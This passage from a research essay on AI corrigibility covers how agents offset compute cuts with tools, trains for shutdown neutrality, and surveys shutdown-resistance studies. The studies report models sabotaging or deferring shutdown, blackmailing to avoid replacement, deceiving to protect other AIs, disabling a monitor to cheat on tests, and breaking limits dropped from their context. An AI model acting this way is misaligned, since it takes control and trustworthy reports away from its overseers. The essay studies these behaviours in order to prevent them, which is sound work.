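The term in brackets is the cross-derivative, which measures how extra compute changes the worth of extra tools. The cut makes tools worth more if the cross-derivative is negative over the range of the cut, and less if it is positive. If the sign changes within that range, the effect depends on the sign of the average. The cross-derivative is 25/√(ct) in the product task, zero in the sum task and negative in the pooled task.

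The sign matters when tool access subtracts from the agent's value. Suppose each unit subtracts 50 points in the product task and 25 in the pooled task, so that t = 1 is the best choice in both before compute is cut. After the same cut in both tasks, the best choice falls to 0.25 in the product task but rises to 1.75 in the pooled task, where the extra tool access replaces all the lost compute.

An agent with a fixed output target behaves differently. If it must deliver 100 points of work, such as a day's invoices, it raises t to 4 in the product task, even though each extra unit is worth less than before. If it needs only 50 points, it can leave t at 1 in every task except the bottleneck one, where no amount of tool access is enough and the agent can reach the target only by avoiding the cut or getting its compute back.

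### Measured trade-offs

Researchers can estimate the sign of a cross-derivative by measuring how much a tool helps a model when it has more compute and when it has less. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (Bellam, 2026) comes close to this. Bellam gave nine openly available models 500 tasks in which they had to find the code that needed changing to address a bug report or request. Every model could search the text of the code, and in some runs it could also search by meaning and use a map of how the parts of the program connect. The table shows how many percentage points these extra tools added to the success rate.

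| Comparison | Gain with more compute or a larger model | Gain with less |
|---|---|---|
| 4-billion-parameter model, written reasoning on or off | 5.2 | 10.1 |
| 14-billion-parameter model, written reasoning on or off | 4.8 | 7.3 |
| 32-billion against 4-billion-parameter model | 2.6 | 10.1 |
| 4-billion against 0.6-billion-parameter model | 10.1 | 5.8 |

Turning off written reasoning is the closest of these comparisons to a compute cut on a working agent. It nearly doubled the gain from tools for the smaller model, which suggests a negative cross-derivative. The difference for the 14-billion model could be due to chance. The apparent reversal for very weak models in the last row depends on the scoring. When Bellam checked only whether a model had found the right files, the four smallest models gained 13 to 18 points and the 32-billion model gained 2.4.

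Bellam also tested why larger models gained less from the extra tools. With text search alone, the 32-billion-parameter model came across all the relevant code in 63 per cent of runs, against 37 per cent for the 4-billion-parameter model, so there was less left for the extra tools to find. But when he put the right code in front of the models in a single line of search results, the larger model's success rate rose by 21.4 percentage points and the smaller one's by 16.4. A search tool can therefore replace some of a model's ability to search, but a model that is better at using the results gains more from the tool.

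The extra tools did not fully make up for the smaller model size. On a larger set of 1,250 tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model with the tools still scored 4.6 points below the 32-billion-parameter model without them. The tools did shorten the smaller model's average run from 15.1 steps to 8.4, so they could also make up for a limit on running time.

Stronger models gain a lot from tools on logic and scheduling puzzles. In *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no budget for extended reasoning solved 18.5 per cent of the puzzles without tools and 70.5 per cent when it could write and run programs. GPT-5.5 went from 66.9 to 80.9 per cent. Pati and colleagues conclude that reasoning and tool budgets are "partially fungible". However, they compared different models, which also differ in how well they can turn a puzzle into a program. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from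 42.6 to 77.5 per cent, while GPT-OSS-120B started only slightly lower, at 39.5, and fell to 36.5.

They then replayed the runs as if the models had only four rounds of tool use instead of eight, which lowered scores by up to 37 points. Sonnet was among the models that owed much of their success to the later rounds. An agent that relies on tools in place of reasoning may therefore be especially sensitive to a second restriction. In the pooled task, cutting t from 1 to 0.25 loses 20.9 points at full compute and 29.1 after the compute cut. But in the product task, the same cut in t loses 50 points at full compute and 25 after the compute cut.

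In *DeepTool* (2026), a tool-using model's accuracy rose with the number of reasoning tokens it was allowed at each step, then levelled off. With too few tokens, the model sometimes did worse than with no reasoning at all. This doesn't settle the sign of the cross-derivative, which also depends on how much the reasoning would have helped without tools. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that tasks with structured files were unsolvable without a tool to open them, so no amount of reasoning could replace the tool.

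Whether restricting one capacity makes another more or less valuable can also depend on how severe the restriction is. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) argues that, within a fixed token budget, tools make some strategies possible that would take too long to write out as text. Suppose a calculation takes 10,000 tokens by hand and 500 with a program. With a budget of 20,000 tokens, the agent can finish either way, so the program doesn't improve its chance of finishing. If the budget is cut to 5,000, the agent can finish only with the program, which becomes far more valuable. If it is cut to 200, the program is worthless because the agent can't finish even with it.

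### Repeated attempts and training

As a model is weakened, the value of repeated attempts shows the same reversal, rising slightly at first and then falling sharply. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Going from one attempt to ten raises that chance by about 50 percentage points when p is 0.5, 55 when p is 0.1 and 9 when p is 0.01.

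Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, found that small models could more than make up for their size in this way. They compared models with fewer than a billion parameters, holding training compute and compute per question fixed. On a language test called LAMBADA, a 37-million-parameter model scored 49.9 per cent, against 27.3 per cent for a more conventionally trained model with 455 million parameters. The smaller model had about 27 attempts at each question and the larger one about two. But a question counted as solved if any attempt was right, so in real use something would have to pick out the right answer. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that extra attempts can be a better use of compute than extra training when the system that picks the answer is good and the task is easy, and that this advantage shrinks on harder tasks.

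*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) discusses a hypothesis by Villalobos and Atkinson that doubling training compute makes up for halving the compute used to answer questions. That is the trade-off in the product task, but it can't hold without limit for every pair of capacities. For example, in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models of up to 3 billion parameters a searchable store of text. A store with one token per model parameter typically gave 91 per cent of the largest gain they observed, and stores up to 20 times larger added little.

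Singh and colleagues also found that whether smaller or larger models gained more from the store depended on the measure. Smaller models gained more in the probability they gave to the right answer, but larger models gained more in accuracy on multiple-choice tests. The product task shows how this can happen, since the cross-derivative of its value is positive but the cross-derivative of the logarithm of its value is zero. Predicting an agent's behaviour requires the sign for the agent's own objective, which may differ from the sign for a test score.

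The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of measure. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how easily research compute and human labour can replace each other, using data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. The main model implied that they do so easily, as in the sum task. A second model, which accounted for the growing size of experiments, implied that they hardly do so at all, as in the bottleneck task.

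### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of the "nearest unblocked strategy" describes another way a restriction can fail. In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, designers see an agent choose a bad strategy X and add a penalty to exclude it. The agent then chooses X′, the most similar strategy that doesn't trigger the penalty. For example, if an agent meant to make people happy gives them heroin and its designers forbid that, it may look for another drug with much the same effect.

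*Nearest unblocked strategy* gives three conditions under which to expect an agent to replace a restricted capacity with another: the agent searches for whatever serves its goal, there are too many similar strategies for anyone to list, and the goal doesn't fully capture what people value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because a designer who forbids the centre square can check every other square. The article compares the problem to people obeying the letter of tax or business rules, who often replace a newly outlawed practice with a very similar legal one.

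In the pooled task, a cut in compute makes tools worth more, but an agent can also switch to a replacement whose value hasn't changed. Suppose an agent has three plans worth 100, 99 and 40 points. If operators forbid the best plan, the agent takes the one worth 99 and loses only one point, although that plan is worth the same as before. Operators can predict the rise in the value of tools if they know how value depends on compute and tools, but they can't predict a replacement strategy that they haven't thought of.

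In this example the agent loses only 1 point, so it has little reason to resist the ban. But the ban also achieves little if the second plan does the same harm. A small loss can therefore be a sign that the restriction is ineffective, and the agent may still resist an effective one.

Arbital's article predicts that the problem will return whenever the agent gains options. A ban that works while an agent has few tools may therefore fail once its tools are restored, even if the ban is unchanged.

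### Whether authorised substitution is resistance

Suppose an agent replaces lost compute with tools it is allowed to use. Whether this counts as partial resistance depends on why the operators ordered the cut, as it does with running for longer. The extra tool use defeats an order meant to slow the agent down, but not one meant to free processors for other users. The agent's actions are the same in both cases, and it may be unable to tell which purpose the operators had.

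One reply is that an agent should do its job as well as it can with whatever it is still allowed to use. Operators would want this if a broken processor had caused the shortage. But a deliberate order to use less compute may also be a sign that they want less work done. If they do, they should tell the agent. Otherwise an agent that pursues its task as required will break the requirement not to offset the restriction, without having disobeyed any instruction.

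The methods for removing an agent's interest in its restriction level don't prevent it from replacing the restricted capacity with another. An agent with exact compensation and an agent that is neutral between commanded levels of compute both still choose the best plan at whatever level they have, even if that plan uses more tools. In the pooled task after the cut, raising t from 1 to 1.75 adds 20.9 points and uses up 18.75, so both agents do it. If designers also class runs by the tool allowance, a neutral agent won't give up value to have that allowance raised, but it will still use whatever the existing allowance permits.

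### Limiting inputs, actions or effects

An order can limit an agent's resources, its actions, or their results. Suppose a company wants its sales agent to bother customers less. It could halve the agent's compute, forbid it to send emails, or let each customer receive only one message a week by any route.

Halving compute limits an input. Inputs are usually the easiest to measure, and limiting them is right if the operator cares about the input itself, such as processors that other users need. Halving compute limits the number of messages only if nothing else can replace the compute. In the bottleneck task, c = 0.25 guarantees that output never exceeds 25, however many tools the agent has. In the other three tasks, it guarantees no such limit unless operators also cap t.

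Operators could instead cap the combined total of compute and tool use. Liu and colleagues measure tokens and tool calls on a single cost scale to compare agents that use them in different proportions. If compute and tools count equally, a combined limit of 1.25 allows the same total as c = 0.25 and t = 1. In the product task, the agent would divide it equally and produce 62.5, instead of 50 under the separate limits. It couldn't make up the remaining loss by using more tools. But a combined limit wouldn't help an operator who is worried about one particular tool.

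A ban on emails restricts one action, so the agent might send text messages instead. Arbital's article recommends listing the strategies an agent may use, rather than the ones it may not. Tallam's "narrow" response is similar because it leaves the agent with a strict subset of its previous capabilities. A list of permitted actions excludes substitutes that nobody thought of, but the agent might still combine permitted actions to get the result the operator wanted to prevent.

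Allowing one message a week limits an effect, so it applies however the agent reaches the customer. To enforce it, the operator has to count messages sent by every route, including those from any helpers. The limit covers only the effect that the operator named, so an agent allowed one message could make it very long. Some effects can be measured only after the harm has happened, and for those the operator may have to limit inputs or actions as well.

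Closing off substitutes also changes how much an agent loses from a restriction. Suppose an agent in the product task scores 100 if it delivers its full target and nothing otherwise. If it can raise t to 4 without giving anything up, it loses nothing from the compute cut. If operators also hold t at 1, it misses the target and loses all 100 points, so it would give up to 20 points to lower the probability of the compute cut by 0.2. Making a restriction harder to offset can therefore give some agents more reason to resist it.

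## Experiments with small trained agents

Most proposals so far are mainly mathematical. Thornley's idea that agents should lack preferences between runs of different lengths is one of the few that researchers have tested by training agents, first in tiny simulated worlds and then with language models.

### Paying less for repeated run lengths

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, used a training signal called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent goes through the same small world many times in a row. Its reward for doing the task shrinks if it has often chosen the same run length earlier in the series. For collecting a coin of value c in run number i, it receives

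λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs with the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length.

If λ is 0.9 and a run can be short or long, then after ten short runs another short one earns 59 per cent of the usual reward and a long one earns 169 per cent. Alternating would earn a high reward, but the agent can't see or remember its earlier runs, so it can vary the length only by choosing at random. Whichever length it chooses, it still earns more by collecting more coins.

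Thornley and colleagues measure the result with two scores. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length:

−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen:

Σ Pr(l) × (expected coins at length l ÷ most possible at length l)

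Their Theorem 5.1 states that any policy which maximises expected reward over a series of two or more runs is maximally neutral and maximally useful. A short calculation, not a published result, suggests that this holds only if the number of runs is limited. With λ at 0.9, two lengths to choose from and 64 runs, an agent that always collects the best coin has an expected total reward of about 66.9 if it chooses evenly, but 67.6 if it chooses one length 70 per cent of the time, because the rarer length earns a growing bonus. With 32 runs, choosing evenly is better, by 32.7 to 30.6. Always choosing the same length is far worse in both cases, so the reward still strongly favours randomness.

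### From one gridworld to unseen ones

In the main example from Thornley and colleagues, the agent moves around a small grid for four steps, or eight if it presses a button. It can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run and one worth 3 in a long run. Agents trained with an ordinary reward for coins nearly always pressed the button. DReST agents pressed it about half the time, then collected the best coin within reach. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents did.

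Each of these agents stored its policy as a table for a single grid, so the study couldn't show whether the behaviour would carry over to new grids. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others. They used PPO and A2C, two common methods for training networks directly from rewards. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 written descriptions of similar choices and tested it on 1,000 more.

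| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, one gridworld | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| PPO, unseen gridworlds | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A2C, unseen gridworlds | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, unseen prompts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

An agent that chose one of two lengths 79 per cent of the time in a single gridworld would score a neutrality of 0.75. That is well short of an even choice, but very different from the behaviour of the ordinary agents, which always chose the same length in a given grid.

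Cullen and colleagues were surprised that the DReST agents were more useful than the ordinary ones. Because the ordinary agents had done better on the training grids, the researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorising those grids.

### Whether the agents pay to avoid shutdown

Agents are trained to choose evenly between fixed run lengths because Thornley's theory predicts that they then won't give anything up to change the probability of an early shutdown. Cullen and colleagues ran a first test of this prediction with 100 prompts in which the language model could influence a human overseer. Influencing the overseer raised the model's expected reward but lowered its reward for any given run length. The ordinary model did so 91 per cent of the time and the DReST model 47 per cent. Since there were only two options, a model that had simply become more random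 could have produced much the same figure.

In October 2026, the researchers reported that the order of the options had partly caused some of their language-model results. They repeated the work with four larger models, shuffling the options and letting the models reason before answering. Neutrality on the new tests was between 0.65 and 0.88.

They also tested more directly whether a model will accept lower scores to make early shutdown less likely. In one prompt, a model is writing a summary of a legal case and has a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown. The summary will score 3 if shutdown is early and 9 if it is late. The model can spend time on a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25 per cent, but this lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an ordinary maximiser writes it, but a neutral agent does not.

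Models trained with DReST paid in 66 to 93 per cent of their answers, 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models trained with an ordinary reward. When the expected gain from paying was small, the difference was 17 to 27 points, and two of the four models paid less than half the time, which added randomness alone would not cause. The models also almost never paid to bring shutdown forward. The training therefore moved all four models in the direction the theory predicts, but they were still far from neutral.

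### What the usefulness score leaves out

Thorstad objects that the usefulness score leaves out what an agent loses by not preferring longer runs. In his example, a run lasts two steps, and a button extends it by three. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect more coins. A DReST agent presses it only some of the time but still gets the maximum usefulness score, because the score compares each run only with the best run of the same length.

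In the gridworld with coins worth 2 and 3, an agent that takes each coin half the time collects 2.5 on average instead of 3. If the distant coin were worth 100 rather than 3, the agent would collect 51 on average instead of 100, but its usefulness score would still be 1.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They write that the expected number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but an agent could score well on that measure only by preferring longer runs, which is the preference they are trying to remove. They rely on Thornley's argument that neutral agents can still be useful when chance affects how long they run, and leave testing that argument to future work. Thorstad reads this as giving up some competence to get the desired shutdown behaviour.

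His criticism is strongest where an agent decides its own run length and nobody else can extend it. If a user can see that the work needs another hour and grant it, the agent doesn't have to prefer the longer run. Applied to restriction levels, the same score would also fail to reflect lost performance. In the running example, an agent that chose full capacity and 0.16 equally often would average 70 points instead of 100 and still score 1. But operators normally choose the level themselves, so this loss would matter mainly where they expected the agent to ask for more capacity when it needed it.

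### An experiment with levels

The DReST studies give no direct evidence about restriction levels, because they vary only when the run ends. Until then, the agent can move and see equally well whichever length it has chosen. An agent could score a perfect 1 for neutrality in these tests and still resist a cut in capacity, since such a cut counts as an injury under the original form of POST.

The reward would be easy to adapt. The count a could cover earlier runs at the same restriction level, and m could be the most the agent can collect at that level. Designers wouldn't need to know m exactly. In one test, Thornley and colleagues left m out of the formula and varied the value of one coin while the other stayed at 1. Neutrality remained above 0.5 for values between 0.1 and 10. In the running example, output at full capacity is only 2.5 times output at 0.16. If the result carries over, DReST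 would tolerate much larger errors than a fixed compensating payment, where an error of 2 points can give an agent a favourite level.

The smallest useful experiment would keep every run the same length and replace the shutdown-delay button with one that changes how many moves the agent gets per step. In the first stage, the agent would choose its speed at the start of each run, and DReST would train it to choose each speed equally often.

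The second stage would measure how many points the agent gives up to influence its speed. As in the earlier example where a POST agent resists a cut in speed, a button could reverse the odds of a cut. Reaching the button would require a detour that loses the agent d points at either speed. With the figures from that example, an ordinary agent should press the button whenever d is below 48, while an agent neutral between speeds should refuse for any d above zero. Researchers could raise d gradually to find the most points each agent will give up, which is more informative than testing whether it resists at one fixed value of d.

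The experiments should also test agents trained only to be neutral about run length. If those agents give up as much as ordinary ones to keep their speed, their neutrality doesn't extend to partial restrictions. Leaving the button available after a speed cut would show whether agents give anything up to get their speed back. Adding a speed not used in training would show whether their lack of preference extends to new speeds.

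Another version could narrow the agent's field of view. An agent that sees only the neighbouring squares can compensate by walking around, so the experiment would also measure how far agents substitute exploration for sight. Cullen and colleagues show their agents the starting layout at every step, so researchers would have to hide this layout and give the agents some memory.

Neither version would test obedience, because the simulator enforces the cut. A test of obedience would have to let the agent take a few more moves than the order allows. Rewarding the right behaviour would also be harder outside a simulator. Cullen and colleagues expect POST to be relatively easy to train partly because anyone can observe when a run ends. An agent's effective capacity is harder to observe, and a faulty meter would credit the agent with keeping to a level when it wasn't.

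### Goals that accept updates

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes a different approach and tests it on a change that leaves the agent running. His method turns an agent's goal into one that accepts updates, where an update may shut the agent down or give it a new goal. Each action now includes a choice to accept or refuse any update that arrives, and refusing uses up nothing. The reward for taking action a in state s is then

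Q(s, a and refuse) + δ if the agent accepts, or Q(s, a and refuse) if it refuses

Q is the total reward that the original goal would yield if the agent refused the update, and δ is a small bonus. The agent considers only this immediate reward when it chooses.

Suppose an agent expects 100 points if it works and refuses any update, and 95 if it first blocks the operators' messages. With a bonus of 1 point for accepting an update, working and accepting is worth 101 points, while blocking the messages is worth at most 96. Because the agent can refuse updates without penalty, it has no reason to give up 5 points to block the messages.

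Hudson's Theorem 3.1 applies to any original goal that gives no intrinsic value to which goal the agent has, and it assumes that the world responds only to the agent's actions, not to its goal. Under these conditions, the new goal gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates, and until the first update request, the agent achieves the original goal as well as before. Hudson warns that an agent might still block updates if it lost nothing by doing so, so operators need update channels that the agent would lose at least a little by disrupting.

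He also criticises Thornley's approach because it reduces performance and leads agents to treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. The second criticism applies to a Neutrality+ agent with equal scales, though designers can reduce the problem by giving unlikely run lengths little weight.

In one of Hudson's gridworld experiments, the transformed agent accepted shutdown in about 90 per cent of runs, which is close to the maximum because the shutdown signal came only 90 per cent of the time. Agents trained in four other ways accepted shutdown in fewer than 10 per cent.

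His second experiment is closer to a partial restriction. An agent earns 1 point for each fruit it picks, ripe or unripe. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggers an update. If the agent accepts, a different policy that picks only ripe fruit takes over, and the run continues. In the setting with the most fruit, an ordinary agent accepted the update about 5 per cent of the time and the transformed agent about 98 per cent. Training agents with a large reward for being updated worked almost as well, but these agents often ignored a ripe fruit beside them to look for a supervised one.

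Hudson also trained agents that could not refuse. They picked an average of 0.33 supervised fruits, compared with 7.8 for the ordinary agents. They had apparently learned to pass up fruit to avoid an update that would have left them running. An operator imposing a partial restriction would worry about this kind of behaviour.

However, accepting the update hands control to a separately trained policy, so the experiment can't show how an agent behaves when it keeps its old goal but has less capacity. Hudson also made the choice all or nothing for simplicity, and notes that an agent could instead specify which updates it accepts, which would suit a range of levels better.

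Extending the method to cuts in capacity raises a further problem. An agent that accepts a cut to 0.16 and keeps its transformed goal still gets rewarded for actions that would serve the original goal in the long run, such as seeking restoration. Designers could calculate the reward as if the agent could refuse the cut at every step. The agent would then have no reason to seek restoration, but it would choose actions suited to full capacity, like the agent that compiles a list of web pages it can no longer open. An operator could avoid both problems by giving the agent a new goal that penalises using more than 0.16.

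Hudson's third experiment uses prompts instead of training. Three language models had to write code that could pass its tests only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it found an intention to cheat. When the prompt told the models they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 per cent of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, they disabled the monitor 1 per cent of the time, although they still tried to cheat in about 92 per cent of cases. The models were following a goal described in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that training would instil that goal.

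## Tests of language models and incidents in use

Cullen and colleagues trained their language models to be neutral about run length. Most shutdown tests use models as developers release them, without this training. In nearly all of these tests, the model is ordered to stop completely, but it can delay or carry on for a while, so the tests still provide some evidence about partial resistance.

### An interrupted maths task

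In a 2026 study that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, the model received a message that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

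Clearer instructions reduced resistance more in some models than in others. When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the prompt added that models should comply even if shutdown interfered with their task, Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when the prompt said that the shutdown instruction took priority over any other instruction.

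*The Law of Stop* (2026), an article on the legal control of AI agents, reports that most models became more likely to resist shutdown when Schlatter and colleagues moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt. Developers would probably have expected the opposite, because they use the system prompt for standing instructions that should outrank anything the user types.

Thorstad thinks the study gives little reason to fear a catastrophe. It used a single, harmless task, and once the instructions mentioned shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. He suggests that the results for the other twelve models could even count as evidence against widespread resistance.

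### The dispute over ambiguous instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, ran a similar test at Google DeepMind. They counted a model as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately, as its instructions required. A model failed if it first saved its answers or looked at the shutdown script, even if it then let the shutdown go ahead. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so its measure would not have recorded these small delays.

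| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown may come and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over the task | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown order comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. In the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 runs each. The clarified prompt also included an instruction to keep asking for the next problem, because Gemini had sometimes stopped doing anything, treating this as the way to accept shutdown.

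Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were unsure which of two instructions to follow. In 89 per cent of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, its written reasoning also included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The researchers don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, and they don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than the researchers' wording, even in the researchers' version of the test.

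One commenter on their post objected that ambiguity is the wrong explanation. The commenter argued that the models recognized that shutdown would stop them from finishing, which is why avoiding shutdown is useful for most goals, but gave more weight to an explicit instruction. Developers can't write an instruction for every harmful action that might help with a task, and the commenter expects such reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

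One of the researchers replied that a model that adopts whatever goal its prompt contains is much safer than one with a lasting goal of its own, because people can add a rule that takes precedence over the task. Both sides agree that the task gave the models a reason to avoid shutdown, but they disagree about how far people can rely on instructions to override that reason.

Grok 4 still resisted shutdown in 67 per cent of runs after the prompt said that shutdown took priority over the task, so ambiguous instructions alone don't explain its behaviour well. However, the rate fell to 2 per cent under the strongest wording, which doesn't suggest a fixed tendency to keep running.

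### Threats of replacement

*Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, tested 16 models in simulated companies. According to the research institute LawAI, each model worked as an email agent with a harmless goal, such as promoting American manufacturing. Almost every model was willing to attempt blackmail or other serious misconduct to avoid replacement or shutdown.

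In one version of the test, the model had no explicit goal, and the company assured it that its replacement would have the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail, according to a passage from the study quoted in the comments on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post. An agent that cared only about getting the work done would lose nothing by being replaced, if it believed the assurance. Some models didn't believe it, and others argued that they had served the company well, so removing them must be bad for the company. Lynch and colleagues thought the blackmail probably came from a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

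Models may also protect one another. OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) summarizes research in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and other models used deception to keep other AI systems from being shut down, although nobody had told them to. If agents did this in use, one that was asked to reduce another's compute might falsely tell the operator that it had done so.

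### Stopping, delaying or refusing

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a study that Thornley co-wrote, is the most detailed test of how models respond to a stop order. The researchers cut off a recording of an agent at work partway through, insert an order to stop and ask a model what it would do next. The model can stop, defer the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check of the order's digital signature and then decide. Continuing the task by issuing the next command also counts as non-compliance.

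The experiment used seven models and 50 recordings from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (real developers working with coding agents). Each model was to be given six reasons for stopping at ten positions in each recording, so the design called for 63,000 responses. The table shows the percentage of responses that didn't comply.

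| Reason for the order | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Emergency halt by a human overseer | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Production failure, resources needed elsewhere | 0.7 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| Scheduled shutdown | 1.0 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Task cancelled | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 95% of token budget used | 1.5 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

Two of the reasons, a shortage of resources and a nearly exhausted token budget, might lead an operator to order a partial cut. But in both cases the order was to stop completely, so the figures don't show whether models would have accepted a smaller allowance. Some models treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry. Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

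Overall non-compliance was highest for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench, at 11.7 per cent. On the same benchmark, the rate was 8.5 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.9 per cent for Kimi. The other four models stayed at or below 1.1 per cent on all three sources.

Deferral is the clearest sign of partial resistance in these tests, because the model neither obeys nor rejects the order. Biyani and colleagues report each model's deferral rate only for a smaller set of runs, about 300 per model on each benchmark, in which models could not check the signature.

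| Model | SWE-bench: deferred | SWE-bench: all non-compliance | Terminal-Bench: deferred | Terminal-Bench: all non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 2.7% | 8.7% | 3.0% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7% | 16.0% | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.7% | 11.0% | 10.0% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 6.7% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
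| Fable 5 | 0.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 23.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol never refused an order in these runs, but it deferred 3 per cent of them on Terminal-Bench, which a test for refusals alone would have missed. For most other models, the most common form of non-compliance was to keep working without registering any decision.

Deferrals were rarer in the main runs, where models could check the signature. They work out at about 0.1 per cent of responses on SWE-bench and 0.7 per cent on each of the other two sources. In SWE-chat, 61 per cent of non-compliant responses came after the model received confirmation that the order was genuine, and four-fifths of those were deferrals. In one SWE-bench run, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown, then deferred it because it hadn't yet submitted its finished repair.

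However, some deferrals were probably mistakes. In roughly a third of the SWE-chat deferrals, the model accepted the order and neither asked for more time nor mentioned unfinished work. It seems to have meant to agree to stop but chosen the wrong command.

### Responses at different points in a run

Suppose a task is worth 100 points, but only once the agent submits it. An agent one step from the end can earn all 100 points by delaying shutdown for one step. At the beginning, the same delay gains nothing, because shutdown would still come before the work was done. An agent that aims to finish should therefore have the strongest incentive for short delays near the end.

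Biyani and colleagues report how non-compliance varied with the order's position in the recording. Their figures only partly fit this prediction, and they combine deferral with every other kind of non-compliance. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3 per cent in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2 per cent in the last, and from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent for DeepSeek. Claims that the work was nearly finished also became more common. On Terminal-Bench, the rate peaked at 4.5 per cent around the middle and fell to 1.9 per cent at the end. Much of the early non-compliance there came from Qwen, which often dismissed early orders as suspicious. In SWE-chat, the rate stayed between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent throughout.

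Suspicion can be sensible when an agent can't tell who sent an order. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop orders in files and query results that the agents read as part of their work. Without a signature check, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 fake orders, Grok 4.6 obeyed 15, Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen obeyed none. Models that readily obey genuine orders may therefore be easy for an attacker to stop. Signed orders would reduce this problem for partial restrictions too, since an attacker could otherwise slow an agent down with a false instruction that no one notices.

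The method doesn't carry out the model's commands, so it can't show how long a deferral would last. It also doesn't test whether a model would try to prevent the order from arriving. Models may behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. Two other models judged how much the transcripts looked like an evaluation, and gave the benchmark transcripts average scores of at least 0.95 out of 1, though SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79.

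### Limits on an agent that keeps working

Unlike a shutdown order, which has to work only once, a partial restriction has to keep working for as long as the agent runs. During long tasks, the software around a model often replaces old messages with a summary to save space, and the summary can keep the goal but omit the limit. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested what happens when an agent no longer sees its limits. In one of their simulated jobs, the agent may prepare to restore an earlier version of some software but must wait for approval before restoring it.

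The experiments varied whether the limits remained visible to the agent and whether it could technically break them. The first covered five models and six kinds of work, with 300 runs in each row.

| Limits still in view | Forbidden action possible | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.3% |
| No | No | 0% |
| No | Yes | 55% |

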